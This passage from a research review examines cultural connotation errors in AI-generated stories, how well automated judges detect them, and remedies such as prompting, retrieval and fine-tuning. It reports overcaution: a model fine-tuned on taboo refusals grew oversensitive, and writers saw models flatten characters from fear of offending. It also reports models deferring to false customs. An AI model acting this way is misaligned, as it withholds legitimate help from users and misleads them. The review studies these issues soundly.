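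Switching languages may not improve a story in the same way. In JuICE, responses in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali contained more thick errors than English responses about the same countries, although weaker writing in those languages may explain some of the difference by adding errors of tone. Eriksson and colleagues found that prompts in local languages only modestly improved models' estimates of everyday norms. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or in Arabic, which the two countries share.

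CulShield found that models broke more taboos when the culture in question was closer to the culture of the prompt's language. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between cultural distance and the violation rate was −0.47, so distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation between cultures. This is hard to explain by ignorance, because the three models that He and colleagues compared knew more taboos from English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe than from West and South Asia.

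He and colleagues suggest that a prompt's language affects how cautious a model is about different cultures, but they didn't test how. One possibility is that naming a distant country in an English prompt signals that customs may differ, whereas asking for a gift for a colleague in Melbourne does not. Another is that the listed taboos for nearby countries are milder, so fewer seem worth mentioning. Comparing equally serious taboos from near and distant countries would help separate these explanations.

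### A preference for pleasant prose

Training may also push models towards agreeable writing, because the people who rate their answers may prefer warm, reassuring scenes to unsettling ones. A model trained on such ratings might end an evening scene calmly, whichever flower was in it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected a related effect in their questionnaire study of emotions.

A tendency to go along with requests could also explain the green hat. In CulShield, Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to the fewest harmless acts of any model (11 per cent in English) but failed 87 per cent of the English traps. A model that tends not to object to anything would probably show this pattern, although one model's results are weak evidence.

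The link between training on people's ratings and connotation errors is still conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving a model the same story openings before and after that training and counting how often the smell of jasmine signals a ghost. If the ghosts were common before the training and rare after it, the training would be the cause. If they were rare all along, the associations in the original training text would be the likelier cause.

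## Whether automated judges find the errors

A model that misses a connotation when writing might still detect it when checking text it didn't write. For example, a model that recommends a green hat for a Chinese friend might flag the same hat in another model's list of gifts. If this worked reliably, developers could screen millions of responses for connotation errors without paying people to read them.

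*JuICE* presents its collection mainly to test whether automated judges find the errors. It tries two older kinds of automatic check, which compare a text with known facts or norms, and then asks ten language models to act as judges and mark the errors.

### Checking the facts

The team adapted its fact-checking method from CaLMQA, an earlier benchmark of questions about particular cultures. The method breaks a text into small claims and looks for evidence for each. Stories make few outright claims about a country, so the team had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, list what each sentence implied about the country. If a character in Bangladesh hurries downstairs to a breakfast of paratha and lentil soup, the implied claims are that both foods are common at breakfast there and that houses commonly have more than one storey.

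Gemma found 15,134 claims in the collection's 33,621 sentences. It then checked each claim for support in Wikipedia articles about the country and, in a separate test, in Google Search results. Any claim without support counted as a suspected error.

Three numbers describe how well such a check works. Precision is the share of suspected errors that really are errors, which here means that the annotators had confirmed them. Recall is the share of confirmed errors that the check found. A check can score well on one of these by sacrificing the other. Flagging every sentence gives perfect recall, for instance, but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

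F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Evidence | Claims without support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 11,052 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Google Search | 2,958 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The Wikipedia check flagged nearly three-quarters of the claims, usually wrongly, because Wikipedia has no article on most details of daily life. The Google check flagged only a fifth of the claims, since the web has something on almost everything, and it missed 91 per cent of the confirmed errors.

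Better search would fix only part of this. In 2,122 sentences, the Google check found support for a claim although annotators had marked a cultural error in the same place. One response correctly defined *han* as a distinct Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, and the search results supported that definition. But the response gave it while describing Korean funerals, and so presented *han* as a feeling about the dead. For Koreans, *han* is a much broader sorrow with roots in the country's history. The error comes from where the definition appears, and the method loses that context when it splits the text into separate claims.

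The jasmine sentence at least makes a claim the method could extract, but the result would depend on whether the search found a page about Javanese ghosts or one about scented candles.

This weakness matters because a fact-checker is designed to catch only invented information, and Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues found that misleading framing was much more common.

### Checking against a norm

CultureBank, the source of the how-to prompts, has its own test, called norm entailment, in which a judge decides whether a response is consistent with the documented norm its prompt came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the test to the 210 how-to responses and passed 98.

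The responses that failed had an average of 8.63 confirmed errors each, and those that passed had 6.08, which is still too many to publish safely. The black garlic truffles that Korean annotators rejected were in a response that passed. The norm concerned sweetened garlic bread, and the judge accepted the truffles as another case of Koreans adapting food to local tastes. Each norm covers only one of the dozens of choices about food, places, manners and mood in a 400-word response.

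### When a highlighted phrase counts as found

In the main experiment, each judge received the user's request, the whole response and one paragraph to examine. It had to copy out any words that were culturally or linguistically wrong and explain why. The team then compared the copied words with those people had confirmed as errors.

A judge rarely highlights exactly the same words as a person, so the comparison needs a measure of overlap. The team used word-level intersection over union (IoU):

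IoU = words in both spans / words in at least one of the spans

A judge's span counted as a match if the result was above 0.2. The confirmed span in the jasmine story has nine words, "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", so the rule would work like this:

| What a judge might mark | Words in both | Words in either | IoU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "jasmine" | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | No |
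| "harbinger of peace" | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | Yes |
| The nine words and 11 more | 9 | 20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| A whole paragraph of 60 words | 9 | 60 | 0.15 | No |

The score ignores a judge's reasons, so a judge that marked "harbinger of peace" because "harbinger" sounded too literary would get full credit without having noticed anything about jasmine. A judge that marked only "jasmine" would get no credit, even if it explained the association with ghosts.

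The team chose 0.2 because its results came closest to those of a slower method, in which Gemma used both spans and their explanations to classify whether they concerned the same problem. If Gemma's classifications are treated as correct, the overlap rule had an average F1 of 0.79, so it is a decent approximation but still goes wrong fairly often. Some of the connotation errors that judges apparently found may therefore be coincidental overlaps, and some that they did find may not have been counted.

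### How many errors the judges found

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51. It found 55 per cent of the confirmed errors, and 46 per cent of the phrases it marked matched a confirmed error.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
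| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the weakest of these judges did better than either fact-checking method. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma marked few phrases and were right more than half the time, while Gemini 3 Flash marked many more and caught the most errors.

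Recall varied with the kind of error. These are the lowest and highest figures among the six judges with the best F1 scores:

| Category | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit language errors | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Cultural connotation | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Cultural specificity | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Cultural missingness | 0.19 | 0.31 |

One of the better judges found about half of the connotation errors, and another found only a quarter. Connotation errors are harder to find than misspellings or wrong facts, but omissions are clearly harder still, probably because there are no words for a judge to react to. A person who notices that a scene in a Seoul sports bar has no beer has to attach the complaint to something in the text, such as the soda, and a judge with the same complaint might attach it elsewhere.

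These figures do not measure false alarms over connotation. A phrase that a judge marks wrongly matches no confirmed error, so it has no category, and the team could calculate precision only for all errors together. A judge that flagged every possible connotation as an error would therefore score very well on connotation recall.

Results were similar on a simpler task. The judges read one sentence at a time, with the rest of the response for context, and answered only whether the sentence contained an error, so disagreements about where a span begins and ends could not affect the score. The best F1 was 0.57, again from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and missingness again had the lowest recall.

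Most judges classified 78 to 85 per cent of the sentences in this task correctly. But only about 18 per cent of the sentences contain an error, calculated from the published scores, so a judge that approved every sentence would be correct about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 classified about 85 per cent of the sentences correctly but found only 24 per cent of those with errors.

### Countries and languages

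The judges did worst on the American responses, with an average F1 of 0.21 across 14 models, and best on the Bengali ones, with 0.42. Differences in the mix of errors probably explain much of this gap, since judges easily find the plain mistakes of language in the Bengali responses.

Four of the 14 models were built for Korea or Southeast Asia, and none of them beat the best general models, even in the language it was built for. On responses in Indonesian, a version of Sahabat-AI, which was given extra training for Indonesian, scored 0.15, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.47. The Sahabat-AI model is also far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that regional training is useless.

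Judges found a larger share of the thick errors in English responses about Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh than in responses about the same countries in their own languages. For Indonesia, the difference was 7 percentage points. A company that tested its judge only in English might therefore overestimate the share of errors it would find in other languages, although the errors in the two languages may not be equally hard to find.

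### An answer key that models helped to write

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 proposed many of the errors that people later confirmed. People marked only about 2,400 errors before anyone checked them, so at least two-thirds of the 7,470 in the final collection must have come from the models alone. This favors newer models from the same two families. If Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to find the same errors as Gemini 3 Pro, its score will be high partly because Gemini 3 Pro proposed many of the errors used for scoring.

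To allow for this, the team scored the judges again using only the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 0.48, so every judge missed more than half of those errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.46.

F1 scores fell much further, to 0.26 at most, but much of that drop comes from the scoring. Suppose that a response has seven confirmed errors, two of which people found and five of which only the models found. A judge marks eight phrases. Four match confirmed errors, and one of those four is an error that a person found. These numbers are invented:

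| Answer key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven errors | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.53 |
| The two that people found | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.20 |

The judge's output is the same in both rows. In the second row, three of its correct finds count as false alarms because a model had proposed them first, even though two people had agreed that they were errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's real figures show the same effect. Its F1 of 0.25 and recall of 0.46 on the errors people found imply a precision of about 0.17, compared with a precision of 0.46 on the full collection.

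Recall on the errors people found is therefore the fairest single measure of what the judges miss. Precision is harder to measure with either answer key. *JuICE* doesn't claim to list every error, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors that no annotator noticed.

### Giving judges the categories

The instructions in these tests mentioned only "cultural or linguistic errors". A judge might do better if told that such errors include unwanted symbolism and missing context, so the team gave Gemma definitions of seven error categories, examples, or both. The examples were two paragraphs for each category, with the errors marked, and two paragraphs without errors. A control version had examples of thin errors only.

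| Instructions to Gemma 4 31B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| With examples of thin errors only | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| With definitions | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| With examples of every category | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| With definitions and examples | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

With both kinds of help, Gemma's recall rose by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. It also raised more false alarms, so its F1 rose by only 0.01, which is less than the variation between runs with differently worded instructions. Among the thick categories, only incoherence showed a statistically clear improvement, so the experiment doesn't establish that the guidance helps with connotation in particular.

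Giving a judge examples of only thin errors, such as misspellings and wrong dates, lowered its recall in four of the five thick categories. The examples apparently biased it toward errors of the same kind.

The team also tried the guidance on two Gemini models, with one run for each version of the instructions. On average, recall on thick cultural errors rose by 12 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 for Gemini 3 Flash. Precision fell by about 4 points for both, and F1 fell by 0.01 and 0.02 respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on plain language mistakes went down a little, which suggests that the guidance also changed which kinds of errors the model marked. If it had only made the model mark more phrases at random, recall should have risen for every kind of error.

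Whether this is a good trade depends on who reads the results. An editor who checks every flag by hand may accept some extra false alarms to catch more ghosts. A developer who uses the flags to rank models has less reason to accept them, since about half of Gemma's guided flags matched no confirmed error.

### Judges that know where to look

Judges do much better when they are given a specific question to answer. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judge models decided whether a response followed a particular documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators on about 86 per cent of labels. Where they disagreed, the judges were usually stricter.

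*ScopeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.5 sort replies into appropriate, evasive and harmful, using the same written rules as two human annotators. The model's Cohen's kappa with the agreed human labels was 0.72, not far below the 0.78 between the two annotators. The model was least reliable at recognising evasive replies, with a kappa of 0.62.

Judges also came close to human agreement in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where they scored models' answers to riddles from many communities. Their kappa with native speakers was about 0.8, and agreement ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. However, they were too generous to the strongest models, and together accepted 9 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. People were more likely to disagree about an answer when two judges did, so comparing judges could help decide which answers need a human reader.

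Kappa and F1 measure different things, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 0.51. The difference between the tasks probably matters too, because a judge given a norm, a set of rules or a riddle has only that one thing to assess, whereas a judge reading a story must first notice that the jasmine is worth assessing. Models also have difficulty noticing such details when they write.

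### Newer models

The models tested as judges on *JuICE* came out in May 2026 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have published results for them on *JuICE*. The closest evidence comes from a study of film translation.

Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, studied 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russians still quote in everyday life. They took the lines from polls in which a blogger's readers named their favourites. In one film, a kindly kindergarten director plays the wolf in a children's show and introduces himself with a mock-menacing rhymed couplet. Russians now quote it to jokingly present themselves as formidable. Unaided models almost always translated it accurately but lost the joke by using plain, unrhymed prose.

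GPT-6 Sol translated the films under six conditions, including no help, a list of the famous lines, and a human-approved note on why each line was difficult. Zamaraeva ranked the six conditions by how well the famous lines were translated, and the researchers compared this ranking with those from two automatic methods that both used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

| What Claude Sonnet 5.5 received | Average correlation with the human ranking |
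|---|---|
| The whole film, with instructions to list problems | −0.21 |
| Only the famous lines, each with an approved note and translation | +0.80 |

So a recent model was useless as a judge in one set-up and good in the other. The instructions for the whole-film version mentioned humour and cultural references that fail to come across, so a lack of guidance can't fully explain the difference. Part of the reason is that the score covered every subtitle, so a few ruined jokes made little difference among thousands of routine lines. A judge might notice the flat couplet and still give the film a good mark.

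The high figure also needs some care because Zamaraeva both approved the notes and made the ranking, so the judge was working from Zamaraeva's reading of the lines. In one condition, the translator had received the approved translations, which the judge was told to treat as error-free. Without that condition, the correlation was 0.67. The researchers use the judge to apply Zamaraeva's understanding to far more translations than she could read, and don't present it as an independent critic.

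Current models could only partly supply that understanding themselves. When they searched the web for each film's famous lines, they found most but not all of them, and their notes improved the translations less than the approved notes did. Fans also publish lists of famous film quotations, which makes them easier to look up than connotations that few people have listed, such as what an evening scent suggests in a Javanese house.

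### Grades for whole stories

Many developers want a single score for each response rather than a list of phrases. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of scoring on 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes, set in five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities and five judge models, including GPT-5.5, scored the stories from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted the communities' cultures.

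| Community | Correlation between judges and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's scores had a statistically reliable correlation with the human graders' scores. The AmaXhosa graders agreed with one another about as well as the Luo graders did, so disagreement among them can't explain this. The judges followed the Luo graders' opinions closely but not the AmaXhosa graders', and a developer could not have seen this difference from the judges' scores alone.

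A judge can also rank stories sensibly and still give the wrong marks. People from the Xichangana community gave the Xichangana stories 24.5 on average, while the judges' marks were 35 to 45 points higher. One participant explained that nobody wears a hat to a medical consultation, because people consider it disrespectful. Others noticed Brazilian grammar in stories meant for Mozambique. A developer relying on the judges would have thought these stories were fairly good. Two of the judges marked the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low.

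Fluent language may help mislead automated judges. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had models explain customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria, such as what a family reads into a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. A native-speaking linguist and an automated judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1,238 answers. They agreed closely about the quality of the language (weighted kappa 0.83) but hardly at all about whether the answers were true to the culture (0.11), which the judge scored far too leniently.

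Gemini 2.0 Flash was too unreliable on this material to mark answers about it. The linguist rated only 26 per cent of its explanations fully correct when it answered the same kind of question, although it picked the right option 97 per cent of the time when the questions were multiple-choice. This contrast suggests that it might have judged better if it had been given the correct answers. The model is now old, and because there was only one human scorer, some of the disagreement between the model and the linguist may reflect the linguist's own views.

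### A judge trained for the purpose

All these judges are general-purpose models following instructions. In *ExCAM*, Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) instead trained models specifically to mark cultural errors, rate them as minor or major, and explain them. On a test set in which about half the texts contained an error, their best version was correct about 80 per cent of the time, more than 10 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.

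Most of the errors were wrong answers to quiz questions, such as naming Christmas as the most important family holiday in China. A language model wrote the rest by inserting mistakes into correct texts. Human reviewers judged nearly all the inserted errors they sampled to be at least partly valid. But none of the errors were ones readers had found in ordinary model output, and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than those that occur there.

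The balanced test set also makes any judge look more reliable than it would be where errors are rarer. In one analysis, ExCAM passed 87 per cent of the correct texts and flagged 72 per cent of those with errors, so on a balanced set about 85 per cent of the texts it flagged would contain errors. If it did equally well on single sentences from *JuICE*, only about 18 per cent of which contain an error, that share would fall to about 55 per cent.

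Leiter and colleagues' results on irony suggest that automated judges may struggle with connotation. One of their nine sources asked whether people in a given country would take a remark as ironic. Versions of ExCAM trained on the other eight did no better than chance on it. They had learned to spot wrong facts and customs, but that skill didn't carry over to judging what a remark implies.

### When there is no single right answer

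Every score so far assumes one correct verdict for each text. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested that assumption in *CuBEs* for a related kind of judgement. They asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, whether an AI system in a short scene had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of the 11 underlying questions. For four, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. Majorities in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria counted it as bias when a scene invoked a stereotype, while majorities in the other countries called it only partly biased or not biased.

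With five people per country, one or two could change a majority. The result is still relevant to sentences like the one about the Black tutor, where the objection depends on how much a reader minds a hint of prejudice. Even a knowledgeable judge will be too strict for some readers and too lenient for others if it applies one fixed standard.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best of four judge models, had a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the majority in each country. All four models agreed most with the majority in countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Some of the judges' apparent errors in other countries may therefore reflect disagreement among the people they are supposed to match.

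## What reduces the errors, and at what cost

Users and developers can try to prevent connotation errors by changing the prompt, what the model looks up, or how it is trained, or by having people who know the culture check the final text. Nobody seems to have counted connotation errors in stories before and after applying any of these remedies, so the evidence comes from related tasks, mostly giving advice about manners.

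### Saying more in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which culture it is writing for. *The Culture Within* measured the effect with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do with it. According to the atlas, Indonesians don't open a present straight away. Three fairly small models gave free-form advice, and the table shows how often it matched the documented custom.

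| What the prompt added to the situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country and the custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

When the prompt named no country, the advice suited five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Stating the local custom in the prompt helped much more, but a user who can state the custom hardly needs the model's advice.

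A hint about what matters to people in the situation requires less of the user. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan full of errors, and the hint is that avoiding offence is important. Giving the country and such a hint improved the fit by 8 to 13 points over giving the country alone. For the jasmine story, a user could write that it is for Javanese families, who should find the evening comforting. This names the region and the reader as well as the country, and the user doesn't have to know about the ghosts. It might work, but nobody has tested it on stories.

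Other studies prompt a model to answer survey questions as a person from a given country would. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that this brought the answers of seven of eight models closer overall to real answers from the six countries tested. However, the answers for Iran moved slightly further from the real ones, and the prompts for France worked less well than expected. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a better match with survey data doesn't necessarily make open-ended writing appropriate. A model could reproduce Indonesian averages on religion and family and still write the jasmine sentence.

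### Stereotyped local colour

Naming a culture can also make stories more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. With the sentence, the stories were more similar in all five models, although the difference for GPT-4o was tiny. A judge model also rated them more stereotyped. Adjusting the models' internal numbers instead, without naming the country, kept the stories varied and made them less stereotyped, but users of a commercial chatbot don't have access to those numbers.

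Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, looked for the cause of this sameness. They had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, then deleted the words most closely tied to each nationality until a program could no longer guess which nationality a story was for. Deleting 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary was enough. The remaining text shared longer runs of identical words across stories than the complete text did, which suggests that the models were filling in a common template. The researchers give an invented example in which an American boy and an Indian boy both return extra change to a shop, and only the names and details such as the drink, the sport and the city differ.

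That study used fairly old models and short prompts, none of which included a request for a plot rooted in the culture. But the jasmine sentence, which puts a Javanese flower in a calm evening scene that could take place anywhere, looks very much like a product of the same method. Asking for more local detail could therefore produce more connotation errors, because each added flower or dish has associations that the template doesn't reflect. The words themselves can also be offensive. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the words that Bhatt and colleagues deleted were offensive on average, according to an existing collection of rated stereotypes.

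Writers who tried AI tools for *Fabula* (2026), a project to build a storytelling assistant, also described the opposite problem of bland or generic characters. One wanted a sassy older Central Asian woman, like women the writer knew, but the model kept making her bland, which the writer attributed to a fear "of offending". When asked to make a character Muslim, the model gave the character a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else.

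### Looking things up

A program can also search the web or a stored collection and add what it finds to the prompt, which developers call retrieval. Chen and colleagues tested this with MSQA, their quiz about local facts, by giving several models the same web search results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5 per cent. The researchers say the gains were limited because obscure local facts are often on pages that search engines index poorly, and because models don't always use a relevant page.

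Translating the questions into English didn't solve the problem. In a separate comparison, models without search scored 21.1 per cent in the original languages and 25.5 per cent in English. With search, they scored 25.9 per cent in the original languages and 25.8 per cent in English. The researchers could find direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

Retrieval may be even less useful for things that everybody in a culture knows. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched Google for questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and had GPT-4o score the top ten pages for each question from 1 to 10. For Chinese social norms, the best page for each question scored 2.7 on average, although native speakers knew 96 per cent of the answers without looking them up. For Chinese proverbs and slang, native speakers knew 56 per cent of the answers,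 but the average score was 6.5. The scores are low partly because web pages seldom answer a question directly. The difference still suggests that people write down what others need to look up but not what they take for granted.

A model may also rely on an inaccurate page. *The Culture Within* tested false customs, such as the claim that Indonesians open presents immediately. When the prompt attributed the claim to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 7.5 per cent of the models' advice still fitted the real custom, compared with 43 to 91 per cent when the user expressed doubt about the claim. Retrieved passages usually come with a source, so models are likely to repeat their mistakes. Some collections deliberately include stereotypes. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) describes one with about 468,000 entries, of which 6,871 state a stereotype about a group. These entries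 are labelled as stereotypes, but a model might still use them to add local colour.

Even a correct and relevant page may not be enough to fix a story. Suppose a search finds that many Javanese people associate a sudden smell of jasmine with spirits. The model might explain this as a guidebook would, which would sound odd to a Javanese reader who already knows it. Or it might turn a gentle visit into a horror story. The fact doesn't determine whether a boy in the story is frightened, whether his grandfather pretends not to notice, or whether the smell comforts them both because the grandmother has recently died.

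Kommers and colleagues give the example of the Kula, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A reference book can explain that these objects represented achievement and status. But to make readers feel why a man would risk drowning for an armband, a writer has to show how bringing it home affects him and his neighbours.

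### Training on taboos

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. He and colleagues used it to train models to avoid taboos they could already identify. They prepared 658 new cultural-trap questions, worded differently from those in CulShield, and had GPT-4o write answers containing a refusal, the reason for it and an alternative. The answer about the green hat starts with "Sorry, I can't help with that", explains what the hat implies, and recommends another colour or another present.

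Training Qwen3-8B on these traps alone greatly reduced its violations, but it also answered fewer direct questions correctly. The researchers concluded that the model had become too sensitive. To correct this, they added 2,432 answers based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and the final training set also contained 24 direct questions about taboos. In one of the survey examples, the model has to say how far a Chinese person would agree that knowing about science is unimportant in daily life. These are the results in English:

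| Training of Qwen3-8B | Traps failed | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.6% |
| Traps only | 22.0% | 69.0% |
| Traps, survey answers and direct questions | 23.3% | 78.1% |

With the full training set, failures also fell from 70.7 to 27.3 per cent in Chinese and from 65.0 to 39.5 per cent in Spanish. Accuracy on direct questions rose by about three points in Chinese and dropped slightly in Spanish. Two other models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, improved by about as much or more.

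The evidence that the survey answers fixed over-sensitivity is weaker, because the paper gives no over-sensitivity rate after training. Before training, Qwen3-8B objected to 13.9 per cent of harmless acts in English. The researchers infer this from the direct questions, but these are a poor test because the right answer is no, so an overcautious model should get more of them right. The model trained only on refusals may have scored worse because it refused to answer these questions, when the scoring program was looking for a yes or a no. In that case, the 24 direct questions may have solved the problem and the survey answers may have contributed little. Running CulShield's own over-sensitivity questions on the trained model would show whether it had become overcautious.

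The baselines are also inconsistent. In the paper's main results, the untrained Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 69.9 per cent with reasoning on and 63.2 per cent with it off, not 75.6. Measured against 69.9, training on traps alone barely reduced accuracy. The untrained model's failure rate also differs, at 69.4 or 75.6 per cent instead of 67.5, but the improvement on traps is large whichever figure is right.

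The test result may also overstate how well the model would handle an unfamiliar taboo, because the training examples and the test can cover the same taboo, as they do with the green hat. Training a writing assistant to refuse also makes it less useful to writers who use these connotations on purpose. A Chinese novelist who gives a character a green hat to show that his wife is having an affair doesn't need a warning about what it means.

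*The Culture Within* tested fine-tuning on advice, using countries left out of the training. Training on correct advice alone made Llama-3.1-8B's advice fit local customs more often when the prompt gave only the country. But it also made the model more likely to accept a false custom stated in the prompt. Its advice withstood false customs 6.3 per cent of the time, down from 17.1. Adding examples that correct false customs raised this to 85.9 per cent, so the model had learned to check claims even about countries outside its fine-tuning data. However, these examples also made its advice fit a true custom stated in the prompt less often, 85.5 per cent of the time instead of 91.5.

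That loss matters because connotations vary within a country. A user might explain that the smell of jasmine at night fondly reminds her family of her grandmother, and a model trained to doubt such claims might tell her that Indonesians fear it. The researchers warn that such a model can dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community.

### Preferences of native speakers

Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people preferred. Guo and colleagues had native speakers rate answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the speakers' own culture. They then trained models on the best and worst answers to each question. GPT-4o scored the models' free-text answers to new questions by comparing them with answers written by people, and its scores closely matched those of native speakers.

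| Average score before and after training | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

The gains were modest, but usually larger than those from general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. They were also more consistent than the effects of prompting. Role-play prompts given to models without this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score in Chinese from 7.3 to 7.9 but lowered Gemma2-9B's in Arabic from 5.3 to 4.1. Mistral-7B hardly improved with training, and the researchers think that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preferences can help. If so, preference training might teach a model to use what it has already learned about jasmine, but not to recognise a symbol that rarely appeared in its earlier training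 data.

People can't rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict the ratings. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example set at a farewell party in a German office, where the custom is to open a present in front of the givers. General reward models preferred an answer in which the recipient warmly thanks everyone and opens the present later in private. This gives some support for the suspicion that training on people's general preferences favours pleasant writing over writing that fits the culture.

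Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on situations from 19 cultures and used it to train several language models. Qwen3-4B's score on their own test of open-ended advice rose from 3.27 to 3.69 out of 5. The preferences used to train the reward model came from a GPT model that was shown the relevant custom, not from native speakers, and a GPT model also graded the test. The results on *CultureForest* are a little more informative because it has its own questions and scoring method, although some of the same researchers built it. There, Qwen3-4B gained 1.4 points out of 100, Qwen3-8B gained nothing and a weaker model gained 12. Training Qwen3-4B with a general reward model instead cut its score from 56 to 24, although badly formatted answers may account for some of that drop. Training with the cultural reward model also tended to worsen answers that had already reflected the custom clearly.

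Another approach is to train the reward model to write down what people in the culture would look for in a response before judging it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that this improved the reward model's judgements by an average of over 10 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how well a language model trained with the reward model would write.

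### Review before release

Community members can read the finished text and mark the errors. The main evidence for this approach comes from *JuICE*, in which thick errors made up a larger share of the errors people found than of those models found. But neither *JuICE* nor the Indian story study corrected the texts and recounted the errors, so nobody knows how many connotation errors a review would remove.

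Review also takes a lot of people. Bhagat and colleagues needed more than a hundred readers for their stories about India, even with only one reader per story. A publisher can review a children's book this way because its text is fixed, but a chatbot writes new text for every user. Reviewers can only read samples and hope that developers fix the causes of any errors in them.

Besides marking errors, members of a community can help decide what reviewers look for. Qadri and colleagues argue that they should, because outsiders may choose the wrong things. For example, AI researchers often measure the diversity of pictures by skin tone, which may not matter locally. For their own workshops, Qadri and colleagues relied on local partners to say which differences mattered. Hindus are a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka but not in India, so a panel that represents religious minorities needs a different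 makeup in each country.

### One meaning for a divided community

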